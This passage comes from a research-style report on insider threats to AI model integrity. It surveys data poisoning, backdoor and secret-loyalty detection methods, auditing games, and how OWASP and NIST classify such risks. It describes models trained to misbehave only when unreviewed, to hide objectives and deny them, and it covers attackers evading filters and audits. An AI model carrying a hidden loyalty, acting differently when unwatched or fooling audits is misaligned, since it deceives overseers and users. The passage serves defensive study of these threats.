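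They also point out that no framework for preserving integrity matches RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which covers keeping weights secret. RAND, an American research organisation, defined five security levels by the attackers each should withstand. Level 1 should stop amateurs; level 2, professionals making opportunistic attempts; level 3, criminal syndicates and insiders; level 4, the standard operations of leading state hacking agencies; and level 5, those agencies' top-priority operations.

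RAND's security levels grade protection against stealing weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts frontier AI companies at roughly level 3, which would mean that they can already stop insiders from stealing weights. A company at that level might still be unable to stop an employee from poisoning a dataset. The commentary itself cites a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group reached Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release.

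### Anthropic's commitments on insiders

Anthropic has published its commitments on insiders in unusual detail, so readers can follow how they changed. In October 2024, it described non-binding plans for a structured insider-threat programme, several levels of clearance, provenance records for software packages and simulated insider attacks. At that point its policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats that its ASL-3 security standard had to withstand. On 14 May 2025, the company widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It activated the standard later that month, when it released Claude Opus 4.

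The word "sophisticated" is misleading here, because the definition depends on access, not skill. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) quotes the policy's definition of a sophisticated insider as someone who has permanent access to systems that process model weights, or can request temporary access. A basic insider has no such access and cannot request it. The standard's scope would therefore exclude most engineers who tune the weights but include a rater who never uses those systems.

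The company nevertheless introduced controls that would hinder such engineers. To access model weights, staff must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their access expires automatically. Anthropic required signed changes and additional reviews for some code repositories, and it built software through a pipeline that verifies signatures under SLSA. At the time, 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles, near the bottom of the 5–10% range it had planned. The standard's stated purpose was to prevent theft, so it is not evidence of how well these controls prevent tampering.

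Critics doubted that Anthropic met even the narrower standard. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* notes that under this standard the company promised protection against corporate espionage teams, and argues that these include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic rents computing power from some of these companies, so their staff are potential insiders too.

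Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective from 8 July 2026, keeps the ASL-3 protections and adds plans for when AI can automate or dramatically accelerate research. It recommends that every frontier developer then make a strong case that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could not use its systems to help cause a catastrophe. The recommendation covers unauthorised changes to models and extends to the chief executive. Following it would close the gap in the 2025 standard, but Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

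Anthropic's plans for itself are mainly about record-keeping. It wants to log all critical AI development activities in one place and have AI search the logs for security threats, concerning behaviour by human or AI insiders, and training data that conflicts with its published principles for Claude. The October 2026 update of its safety roadmap sets a target date of 1 January 2027 for moving towards this state, which the company calls "eyes on everything". It treats roadmap goals as public targets, not firm commitments. It also thinks AI could automate research as soon as early 2027, so the records would be ready only just in time.

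### Evidence of adoption

Some of these measures are in use. By October 2026, Anthropic was signing all of its internal token traffic, the fragments of text that its models process inside the company. It had also built a prototype that checks whether answers in a live product come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic's *Previous goals* explains that the company took on this project because attackers might alter a model after training, and reliable checks of its outputs would greatly reduce that threat. The signing has so far caught one harmless glitch, which shows that the check can detect a rare fault in real traffic.

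Such a check addresses Davidson's worry that an insider might replace an approved model. It would not help with the bank's adapter, since the answers would come from exactly the weights the bank had approved.

Anthropic also stopped routinely testing a representative sample of its tuning data and rewards for conflicts with its principles, because the tests had found nothing that existing reviews had missed. A later test also found nothing. Stopping saves effort and is reasonable if the main danger is obvious mistakes, but the clean results are weak evidence that nobody had tampered with the data. The tests looked for serious problems that Claude could detect, and a careful insider would choose examples that Claude was likely to miss.

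In spring 2026, Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It also froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month, rebuilt the review process and required every repaired environment to pass certification again. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of environments for faults such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could obtain by cheating. Although the company was looking for errors rather than sabotage, its findings show that reviewing tuning materials can uncover many problems.

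These are one company's accounts of its own work. The failures at xAI and LiteLLM show that a written approval rule may have little effect in practice.

### Slower research

Banerjee and Aarne expect many security measures to reduce productivity so much that companies will hesitate to adopt them. Even a simple approval rule takes staff time. If 100 engineers each need one ten-minute approval a day, the reviews take nearly 17 hours of work a day, or about two full-time jobs. Waiting for approval may cost more than the reviews, because expensive processors can stand idle in the meantime.

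Anthropic's spring campaign gives an idea of the staff and time a larger effort takes. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, took some researchers off training and paused most new product features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their earlier work. The campaign covered far more than insider threats, so these figures do not show how much insider controls alone would take.

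More extreme measures would slow work further. In May 2026 Anthropic was sceptical that it could move its work to isolated networks within a year or two. It has since built trial environments to measure the loss of productivity, and plans to run some models in isolation soon. Pressure to work quickly can also weaken a control that a company has already adopted. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files, to keep up the pace of work. If somebody had tampered with Claude, it might overlook further changes by the same person. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy models from several developers and use them to check each other's work, and a developer could likewise use other developers' models in its own reviews.

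### Monitoring employees

Companies can monitor what happens to models or monitor the people who work on them. OWASP recommends logs that reveal suspicious changes to data, such as changes made outside office hours. Some security specialists would combine computer logs with personnel records of poor performance reviews or missed promotions, so that investigators know whom to watch more closely. Others have proposed giving employees psychological questionnaires or scanning their social media.

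A log of authorised changes may never look suspicious, which is the argument for watching people. Knowing about debts or a grudge could help investigators identify the right person before any damage occurs. But most people with debts or grudges never sabotage anything, and known cases are a poor guide to who does, because companies often keep insider incidents quiet.

False suspicion is a serious problem even with a good detector. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, one of them malicious, and a detector that each year has a 90% chance of flagging that person and a 2% chance of flagging each honest employee. It would flag about 40 honest employees a year, and only about 2% of those flagged would be guilty. Foreign staff and people who work odd hours could easily make up a disproportionate share of those wrongly flagged. If managers treated a flag as proof, they would do more harm to honest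 staff than to saboteurs, and might give the people they wrongly accused a real grievance.

Heavy surveillance can also discourage the reports a company depends on. Colleagues are often the first to notice that someone is in trouble, but many will stay silent if a report means an investigation. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon argued in 2016 that positive incentives, such as support from the employer, play a critical part in reducing insider threats. Employees are more likely to use a reporting channel that usually leads to help, and it could reach a coerced employee who could not be identified from logs. In March 2026, Anthropic published an updated policy against retaliation that lets employees make informal inquiries about possible breaches of its safety policy. This could help when the person breaking the rules is a manager.

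Recording every change to data, code, weights and prompts is easier to justify than profiling staff. It treats everyone alike, including executives, and accusations rest on what a person did to the model. An engineer whose run went wrong by accident can also use an intact record to clear themselves. But comprehensive logs also show who works with whom, and who has been looking into a manager's decisions. Whoever can search them gains power over everyone else, so access to the logs needs the same second approval and outside record as access to the weights.

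## Detecting tampering in data and trained models

When a colleague approves a harmful change in good faith, the signatures and logs will all be in order. The developer then has to find the harm directly, by checking the data, testing the tuned model or examining its internal workings.

### Filtering the training data

A filter scores each training example for how suspicious it looks. The team then reviews or deletes every example that scores above a chosen threshold.

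In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) measured how well a language model can detect tampered data. They generated conversations in which an assistant encourages extreme acts, such as sabotage, to benefit a particular politician, and diluted them with ordinary chats. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, then rated 100 random conversations from each mixture on a five-point scale of concern.

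| Poisoned share of the data | Poisoned conversations expected in the sample | Conversations with the top rating | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The filter gave its top rating to between a third and a half of the poisoned conversations. In each mixture it also gave that rating to two clean ones, a false alarm rate of about 2%. The samples are tiny, so these rates are rough. Lamerton and Roger consider a single flagged conversation enough to start an investigation, which is sensible when at least a third of the flags are correct but would be much less so if poisoned examples were very rare.

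Suppose that a dataset of one million examples contains 100 poisoned ones, and that a better filter catches 95% of poisoned examples and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. It flags 95 poisoned examples and 9,999 clean ones, so the share of flags that are correct is

95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%.

A reviewer who spends a minute on each flagged example would need about 168 hours, or four working weeks, to find the 95.

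The company could instead delete everything the filter flags, which would also remove 1% of its clean data. Five poisoned examples would remain, fewer than any backdoor described so far has needed. Li and colleagues planted one with 20 triggered examples in a dataset of 440. Souly and colleagues needed up to 90 for a language switch and 250 documents in pretraining, and planting the backdoor in the agent that leaked credentials took about 1,000.

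An attacker who expected this filter would have to submit 1,800 poisoned examples for 90 to survive. About 15% of flags would then be correct, and a reviewer who read 30 flagged examples would probably see four or five poisoned ones. A team that deletes flagged data automatically should therefore read a sample of it, or the team may never learn of the attack.

Real filters may do worse. With rates closer to those of Claude Haiku 4.5, say 40% and 2%, the filter would flag about 20,000 clean examples and miss 60 poisoned ones, enough to plant some of the simpler backdoors. The arithmetic also assumes that the filter misses examples at random, but researchers have found that attackers who know how a filter or an audit works can often get past it. Reading for harmful content does not help against subliminal learning. The filter may itself be a tuned model. Bowers and colleagues reported in 2026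 that 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier, so the people who tune the filter need as much oversight as those who tune the main model.

### Comparing behaviour before and after tuning

A developer can run the same prompts on a model before and after tuning and look for differences. This works well for detecting damage that affects many prompts, such as the weakened refusals that careless tuning causes, but badly for detecting a backdoor, because the two models differ only on prompts the tester is unlikely to think of.

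A tampered model can behave almost exactly like the original on ordinary chats. Lamerton and Roger's tuned models diverged from the originals by less than 0.006 nats per token on such chats, which means that a tuned model gave a typical token about 0.6% less probability than the original did. A tester would not notice this difference, yet the tuned models encouraged extreme acts in about 70% of the conversations that met the hidden condition.

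A brief round of extra training can make the comparison more sensitive. The method of Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, relies on the fact that a model which already has a behaviour needs little training to show it everywhere. The auditor collects 200 to 450 blatant examples of a suspected behaviour and tunes the model on them for about 100 steps, but lets only a random share p of the trainable weights change. The result is a ratio,

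R = (behaviour score after training a share p) / (behaviour score after training all of them).

The auditor repeats this on a control, such as the model before tuning. If R is much higher for the suspect model, that model probably had the behaviour already. The share of weights trained matters a great deal, because training all of them teaches the behaviour to both models, and training very few teaches it to neither.

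Kane and colleagues built five pairs of models. In each pair, one model behaved badly only when its system prompt indicated that nobody would review its answers. Ten prompting tricks, with 100 answers each, failed to tell the two models in a pair apart, but training 5% of the weights separated all five pairs. The method also detected a behaviour that the researchers had not planted in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code that it cannot run. At 5% of the trainable weights, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0 for two behaviours that an earlier large search of prompts had not found in the model.

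The auditor does not need to know the trigger, but does need to suspect roughly the right behaviour. For instance, examples that dismissed safety checks and urged rapid AI deployment exposed a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. That model was one of seven chosen partly because they showed their behaviour clearly, and Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit. The method suits insider investigations better than most other investigations, because a company normally keeps the earlier version of its own model, which is an ideal control.

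### Searching for the trigger

Defenders of image classifiers can often reconstruct a trigger by searching for the smallest change that would push any picture into a given class. An unusually small change suggests tampering. The search adjusts pixel values a little at a time, which is impossible with words. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 27 trillion possible three-token triggers, and the defender usually does not know which response to look for either. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that programs that search for the trigger and the response together tend to oscillate without settling on an answer.

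BAIT, a scanner published in 2025, searches for the response alone. A model gives a response y₁y₂y₃… to a prompt x the probability

p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Without the trigger, a backdoored model will almost never produce the first token of the attacker's response. But the model has also learned which token comes next at each point in that response, so it may produce the rest if given the first token. BAIT therefore takes a few clean prompts, tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the response, and looks for one that leads to the same high-probability continuation whatever the prompt. This can reveal a fixed message but is unlikely to reveal a backdoor whose response varies with the request, such as one that writes insecure code.

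Microsoft published a scanner in February 2026 that requires no knowledge of the trigger or the response. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built it on the finding that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner takes the model's weights as input and works in three steps:

- It prompts the model with the formatting markers that normally frame a conversation, which can make it repeat fragments of its training data, including the trigger.
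- It picks out short strings that recur in this text.
- It puts each string into ordinary prompts and checks for signs of a trigger. The model may attend to the string almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and its choice of next words may become much less varied.

The output is a ranked list of likely triggers. A candidate may not need to match the real trigger exactly, because Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that parts of a trigger often activate the backdoor too. In some models, a single token from the original trigger was enough.

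The scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. For backdoors that write insecure code, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six models. Microsoft tested models of up to 14 billion parameters and recommends the scanner as one defence among several.

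Triggers defined by meaning are harder to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for conditions such as "the year is 2028", assuming they already knew the harmful action. Their tools, which work on the model's internal activity, found the trigger in toy backdoors but failed in more realistic ones. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark for such methods, similarly finds that some techniques can flag a poisoned model but none reliably shows what the backdoor is. A flag alone is still useful to a company that can go back to an earlier checkpoint, but less useful to an investigator, who needs to know what the backdoor does to work out who might have wanted it.

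### Examining internal activations

As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe turns such a list, h, into a single score, w · h, where w is a fixed list of weights. Researchers can find w by averaging the activations for each of two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracting one average from the other.

In the sleeper-agents study of January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed that backdoors could survive safety training. Their colleagues soon found that probes could detect when these models were about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites scores above 99% on AUROC, the chance that a random triggered prompt scores higher than a random ordinary one. The probes worked even when the contrasting prompts were unrelated to the trigger. However, a probe reads activations on a particular prompt, so testing will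 miss the backdoor if no test prompt contains the trigger. Probes are better suited to monitoring a model in use. Nobody knows whether they would work as well on a backdoor that a different attacker had planted in a different kind of model.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters to switch into French or German after a trigger, then examined them with sparse autoencoders. Some features separated triggered prompts from other text almost perfectly, but those features did not necessarily control the switch, so finding one may not give an engineer a way to disable the backdoor. Removing certain other features did suppress the switch. The study started from known triggers, which a real investigator would not have.

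Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, do without the trigger. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but gets no examples of the hidden one. They then give both models new prompts and measure the gap,

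s(x) = Σ ‖h_copy(x) − h_suspect(x)‖,

summed over the layers. The gap should be small on ordinary prompts and large on those that contain the trigger or resemble it. The output is a ranking of prompts, and the auditor reads the top of the list for clues.

The researchers ranked the same 518 groups of prompts for every suspect model. They scored the top ten of each ranking on a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups came first and a random order gets about 0.01 to 0.02. The rankings for eight backdoored models scored between 0.30 and 0.80. One of these models responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter with a Voldemort quotation. Its actual triggers scored up to 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, while near misses scored about three or four. The method depends on having near misses to rank. The researchers added a few such groups by hand, assuming that any large collection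 of prompts would contain them. That is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for an arbitrary password.

The same study casts some doubt on the premise of Microsoft's scanner, because one of the new backdoors showed only weak signs of memorised training data. Activation matching strengthened those signs, so the two methods may work better together.

### Audits with many tools

In an auditing game, one team hides a behaviour in a model and other teams try to discover it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game in 2025. They trained a model to give answers that reward models wrongly favour and to conceal that it was doing so, then gave it to four teams. The three teams that could examine the weights and the training data found the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read the answers, failed to find it.

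This is encouraging for a company that investigates its own model, since its staff have the same access that the successful teams had. But four teams and one model are not enough to separate the effect of access from that of skill or luck. A game with human players is also hard to repeat, because the players know the answer afterwards.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI investigator instead of human teams, and 56 models instead of one. They trained each model, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to confess when asked. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The table gives the success rates with different tools, averaged over all the models.

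| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many starting texts written by a second model, which the target continues | 58.0% |
| Many prompts for which the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many prompts with the first words of the answer supplied | 51.6% |
| Summaries of tests by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Changing the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

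The most successful tools did not look inside the models. Tools that looked inside helped somewhat with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but they helped little, or did harm, with models that had learned it from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. The average success rate for that second group, across all tools, was 22.2%. A poisoner would normally use example conversations, so the second group probably better represents an insider's work.

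Some of the failures were due to the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. It never used the basic version of the text-continuation tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it, and false leads from the honesty tool often distracted it. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and a stronger investigator might do much better. On the other hand, allowing ten guesses is generous, and many of the behaviours appear far more often than a well-hidden backdoor would.

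### Defences outside their own phase

Developers can defend a model before, during or after tuning. Li and colleagues tested defences built for one of these phases against attacks from another, using small models with 1 to 4 billion parameters.

| Attack | Defence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples that make the model obey harmful requests after a trigger | Antidote, which removes weights it judges harmful after tuning | Attack success fell from 84% to 44% in one model, rose from 64% to 98% in another and changed by six points or fewer in three |
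| The same | Safe LoRA, which shifts an adapter towards the weights of a safety-trained model | Fell by 8 to 26 points in four models and stayed at 100% in the fifth |
| A malicious adapter merged with a harmless one | Safe LoRA | Fell by at most about four points, to between 87% and 93% |
| Poisoned examples, as above | BEAT, which detects triggered prompts by their effect on refusals | AUROC between 4% and 74%, compared with 99.6% in BEAT's original tests |
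| A backdoor in the table that turns tokens into numbers | Three kinds of protective training before the attack | 98% to 100% success in every test |

A badly matched defence can be worse than no defence. In the model where Antidote raised the attack's success rate to 98%, it also raised compliance with harmful requests from 4% to 88% when the trigger was absent.

An AUROC of 50% is no better than guessing, and where BEAT scored 4%, it nearly always ranked clean prompts as more suspicious than triggered ones. A defender could reverse the detector's ranking, but would have to know which models to reverse it for, because the direction differed between models. When Li and colleagues allowed false alarms on 5% of clean prompts, BEAT caught at most 2% of triggered ones.

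The experiments do not isolate the phase as the cause. BEAT relies on changes in refusals, and its original tests used safety-trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but three of the five models here had no safety training. The tests of Antidote and Safe LoRA on poisoned examples used only 50 harmful requests for each model, so a difference of ten points could easily be chance. The failures against the merged adapter and the token table are more convincing, because they recurred in every model and have a plausible explanation. Each defence changes or protects one part of the model, and the attacker put the backdoor in another.

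### Secret loyalties

The hardest case for all these methods is a secret loyalty to one person or group, known as the principal. In an ordinary backdoor, the attacker decides both the trigger and the response. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that a loyal model has only a goal and works out when and how to serve it. It might give slightly biased advice in one conversation and do nothing in the next because someone seems to be watching. A search for a fixed trigger would then find nothing. Some loyalties do wait for a password, but the model still decides how to act after seeing it.

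A fully general loyalty of this kind remains hypothetical. Lamerton and Roger built a narrower version, in which the model helps one politician's cause only when a user already holds certain extreme views. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters on about 60,000 conversations, many of which showed the model refusing when the user's views or the politician were different. The trained models acted for a different politician in at most one test conversation in 100.

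Lamerton and Roger tested auditors who could only send prompts and read answers, and varied what the auditors knew. Five prompting techniques detected nothing when the auditors knew only that secret loyalties exist, or when they also knew which user views activated the loyalty. When the auditors knew the politician's name but not those views, the best technique succeeded in 17% of attempts on one model. With both facts, an automated auditor got the trained models to act loyally in 40% to 50% of conversations, but the smallest untrained model also produced loyal-looking answers in 70%. An auditor therefore needs a clean model for comparison even after correctly identifying both the politician and the activating views.

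Lamerton and Roger did not test methods that examine activations, so their result does not show that such loyalties would escape detection by a company with full access to its own model. The behaviour is also narrower than the word "loyalty" suggests, and the trained response is fairly uniform.

Training a loyalty into a model seems to take far more data than training it to answer a fixed phrase with a fixed sentence, which may help a defender. With the same training method, the fixed response worked every time after 896 examples, while the loyalty worked about 70% of the time after 60,000. A contractor could hardly slip in that many conversations unnoticed, though an engineer with control of the dataset might. Banerjee and Aarne rate an insider's technical capability as high and see that person's own access and expertise as the main limits.

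The list of plausible principals is also finite, since few people or governments have both a motive and the means. An auditor who tested 100 principals under 100 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would need 200,000 conversations. At a dollar a conversation, a leading developer could afford this, though Lamerton and Roger consider a search of this kind prohibitively expensive. It is harder to make sure that the conditions tested include the right one.

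Finally, a loyalty meant to last must spread to later models, because today's model will soon be replaced. To spread it, the loyal model has to tamper with training data, code, weights or prompts, and a company can monitor those few places much more closely than every conversation.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that these features make defence feasible. Its evidence that the threat is serious includes loyalties in open models that evade audits, and the behaviour of Grok 4, a deployed frontier model that in July 2025 looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. xAI called this unintended. If so, the case is an example of what a loyalty might look like in a real product, but not evidence that anyone has planted one.

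The paper's evidence that the threat can be addressed is weaker. It is mainly an argument that loyalty to a specific principal gives researchers something definite to look for. The paper also proposes a research programme that includes building test models and measuring existing defences against them. The argument is a good reason to do the research, but nobody has yet shown a method that reliably detects a loyalty without being told who the principal is.

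### How much a company's security leaves for detection to do

How well a company can detect a loyalty depends on what else it controls. In a January 2026 Forethought note, Davidson divided additional research effort among his Plans A, B and C.

| Plan | Audits the trained model | Prevents replacement of the model | Tracks all training data | Research effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | about 40% |
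| B | Yes | Yes | No | about 55% |
| C | Yes | No | No | about 5% |

Under Plan A, the auditors can filter every example before training and recheck the data when a test result looks odd, as the successful teams in the 2025 game could. Under Plan B, an attacker may have added unrecorded examples, and the auditors have only the model to examine. Under Plan C, they may be testing a model that users never interact with.

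Davidson thinks it more likely than not that companies will have reached Plan A by the time a loyalty could cause a catastrophe, because AI will have sped up the engineering. He gives Plan B more research effort because companies are most likely to be at that stage if superhuman AI arrives within a few years. He also wrote that audits without access to a model's internals could probably catch a secret loyalty today. Lamerton and Roger's results, published four months later, are evidence against this claim for narrow loyalties. A broad loyalty that affects many conversations might still be easier to catch.

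One of his proposals for Plan B is to remove a password without knowing what it is. The company would train ten passwords of its own into the model, then train them out, hoping that this also removes the attacker's password. Results on removal are mixed. When Li and colleagues retrained backdoored models on 50 refusals, the backdoor's success rate fell from 56% to 6% in one safety-trained model but rose from 82% to 88% in another.

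## Whether supply-chain categories cover insiders

Signatures, second approvals and tests of the tuned model help only if a company uses them. Many security teams work through a published list of risks entry by entry, so they can easily fail to budget for a risk that isn't listed. The best-known list for language models comes from OWASP, whose volunteers considered an entry on harmful tuners in 2024 and left it out.

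### The candidate that OWASP left out

In 2023, OWASP published its first list of the ten most serious risks to applications built on language models. In June 2024, it asked readers of its newsletter to vote on 34 candidates for the next version. One candidate, "Malicious LLM Tuner", was in the infrastructure group, along with a proposed rewrite of the supply-chain entry and two candidates about exhausting a model's computing resources.

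The newsletter describes such a tuner as "an individual with the technical expertise to manipulate Large Language Models for malicious purposes" by adjusting configuration settings. This describes insiders poorly. It requires expertise but not authorised access, so it covers a stranger who downloads an open model and strips out its safeguards, but not a rater with no technical training who marks the worse answer as better. It leaves out careless insiders because it requires malice. It also mentions only configuration, although insiders can do as much harm through data, labels, code or weights. The category was also hard to rank beside the other candidates, because it was a kind of person and almost all of them were weaknesses or attacks.

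The proposal disappeared over the summer. OWASP's July 2024 newsletter listed agents, document retrieval, prompt injection and leaked system prompts as the subjects that stood out in the vote, and did not mention the tuner. The project planned to merge and cut the candidates by 1 August, and 12 remained for a second vote by the time of OWASP's October 2024 newsletter. "Backdoor Attacks" was still among the new entries then, but the final list, published in November, covers backdoors within its entry on data and model poisoning. OWASP (2024) describes the process as brainstorming, voting and feedback from practitioners.

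None of the newsletters explains why the tuner entry was dropped. Overlap is a likely reason, because other candidates already covered backdoors, fine-tuning that breaks a model's safety, and unauthorised access. The intended reader probably mattered too. According to the July newsletter, the list should tell people what to worry about when they deploy an application that contains a language model. These people usually get the model from somebody else, so for them a dishonest engineer at the model's developer is a supplier problem.

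The right category depends partly on whose risk it is. If an engineer poisons a developer's tuning data, the developer has an insider problem, but a hospital that rents the finished model has a supply-chain problem in the narrow sense. The hospital cannot read the developer's logs or appoint a second reviewer. A list written for hospitals can reasonably put the act under suppliers, but a developer who follows the same list will get advice about its suppliers when the risk comes from its own staff.

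### What the 2025 entries cover

OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* uses the narrow sense almost throughout. It starts from "third-party pre-trained models and data", which it describes as external elements that attackers can tamper with. Most of its ten recommended measures, such as vetting data suppliers, testing a third-party model before choosing it, and checking signatures on external models and code, concern other organisations. The main exception is the advice to monitor and audit environments where several people develop a model together, which could detect tampering by an insider.

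In one of the entry's 13 attack scenarios, a malicious tuner fine-tunes a popular open model so that it scores well on safety benchmarks but misbehaves on chosen triggers, then publishes it on Hugging Face for strangers to download. In another, the attacker infiltrates a supplier and alters an adapter during production, which would cover a planted insider at the supplier. The attacker does not work for the victim in any of the 13 scenarios.

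OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* covers insiders more readily, because its definition depends on what happens to the data, not on who does it. An employed curator who manipulates fine-tuning data to introduce a backdoor fits it exactly. The examples mostly concern outsiders, though. OWASP warns that the risks are particularly high with external data, and in one scenario a competitor forges documents for training. The entry does not discuss raters or reward functions. OWASP recommends watching the training loss for signs of poisoning, which would have helped little in Pallakonda and colleagues' credential-stealing experiments.

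In January 2025, rharang argued in *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release* that OWASP's poisoning entry was not distinct enough from its supply-chain entry and omitted the most important protection, access control on the training data. Cleaning a dataset achieves little if someone can contaminate it again. The critic works in language-model security and had contributed to the previous list but not to this one. The complaint is fair. OWASP recommends version control for data and limits on which sources a model can reach, but neither determines who may edit the dataset.

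Access control does reduce the risk from insiders. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who can edit a dataset has a 0.1% chance of abusing that access in a given year. With 200 such people, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

With ten people it is about 1%. But the ten who keep their access need it for their work, and a permission system cannot distinguish a curator's good edits from the same curator's bad ones.

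Neither entry covers the edit to Grok's system prompt in May 2025. The 2025 list has a separate entry on system prompts, but it is about leaks rather than unauthorized changes. The abandoned candidate, though flawed, included "adjusting configuration settings", which fairly describes what happened at xAI eleven months later.

### The 2026 edition

OWASP (2026) dates its current list to 3 August 2026. The list ranks supply chain fourth, and data and model poisoning fifth, each one place lower than before. The security vendor Invicti reports in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that the poisoning entry "absorbs fine-tuning subversion" and that the supply-chain entry includes "artifact-trust failure", which presumably means trusting a file that should not be trusted. Another vendor, Mend.io, approves in its own summary, *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, of OWASP consolidating its categories instead of adding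 new ones.

"Fine-tuning subversion" is a better name than "Malicious LLM Tuner" because it describes an act, and so applies equally to an employee, a supplier and a thief with a stolen token. A careless tuner is still hard to place. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* paraphrases the poisoning entry as concerning an adversary who corrupts data or model files, which does not describe an engineer who unintentionally weakens a model's refusals by tuning it on school maths problems. The edit to Grok's prompt would still have no obvious entry. OWASP renamed the entry on system prompts "Hidden Context Exposure" and widened it to include tool descriptions and retrieved text, but the entry is still about disclosure.

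OWASP also checked its vote against recorded incidents for the first time. According to the security company ReversingLabs, the project gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI, and 6,639 of the records had enough detail to classify. The vote carried three quarters of the weight and the incidents one quarter.

Incident data improves the ranking of many risks but understates the risk from insiders. Vulnerability databases mainly record flaws in products. Nobody files a report there when a firm quietly dismisses a dishonest rater, and hardly any cases of insiders altering a model have become public. If votes made up three quarters of a risk's score and incidents the rest, a risk that voters scored 6 out of 10 would fall to 4.5 if the record contained no incidents.

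OWASP's project leaders kept prompt injection first in their top ten, although Invicti reports that incident counts alone would have pushed it off the list. They did so partly because they think good defences explain the low count. A ranking might also allow for insider attacks that go uncounted because they are concealed, but this would be harder to justify, since there is little evidence of how many such attacks occur.

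The incident data also suggests that voters underrate accidents. They ranked misinformation near the bottom, although it was near the top in the incident data. Mend.io concludes that security practitioners pay more attention to attackers than to damaging failures that involve no attacker. If that is right, the same voters would probably underrate careless tuning too.

OWASP's list has an entry for models with excessive permissions but no equivalent for people. HackerDNA's summary says the entry, "Excessive Agency", which rose from sixth place to third, concerns models with more functions, wider permissions or more autonomy than their task requires. In a comment on the 2025 version, rharang wanted to rename it after the failure to apply least privilege, the principle that nobody should have more access than the job requires. The same three faults apply to a tuning engineer who can edit the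 data, start the run and release the result without anyone else's approval.

### Where other frameworks put the same act

The 2026 edition expands its mappings to frameworks from NIST and other organisations, according to OWASP's September 2026 announcement. These mappings help teams translate between lists, but the major frameworks classify insiders differently. Suppose an engineer adds poisoned examples to their employer's tuning data.

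OWASP would classify the engineer's act differently in its AI Exchange, a longer guide separate from the top ten. The guide sorts threats by when and where they occur. Data poisoning and direct tampering with a model in the development environment are development-time threats, and poisoning through a supplied model has its own heading. The guide also treats securing the development infrastructure, including training data, test data and model parameters, as a separate control from managing the supply chain. Under this scheme, the engineer's act clearly belongs to the developer's own environment.

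NIST takes nearly the opposite approach in AI 100-2, its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It classifies data poisoning and model poisoning as supply-chain attacks for generative models, but treats poisoning as a separate class for predictive models, such as image classifiers. The same false label can therefore fall into different categories depending on the kind of model it harms, which is hard to defend on principle.

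NIST more usefully describes attackers by what they know and what they can control, such as part of the training data, the labels, the model or the source code. An insider is someone who starts with some of these capabilities. This rightly distinguishes a rater from a tuning engineer.

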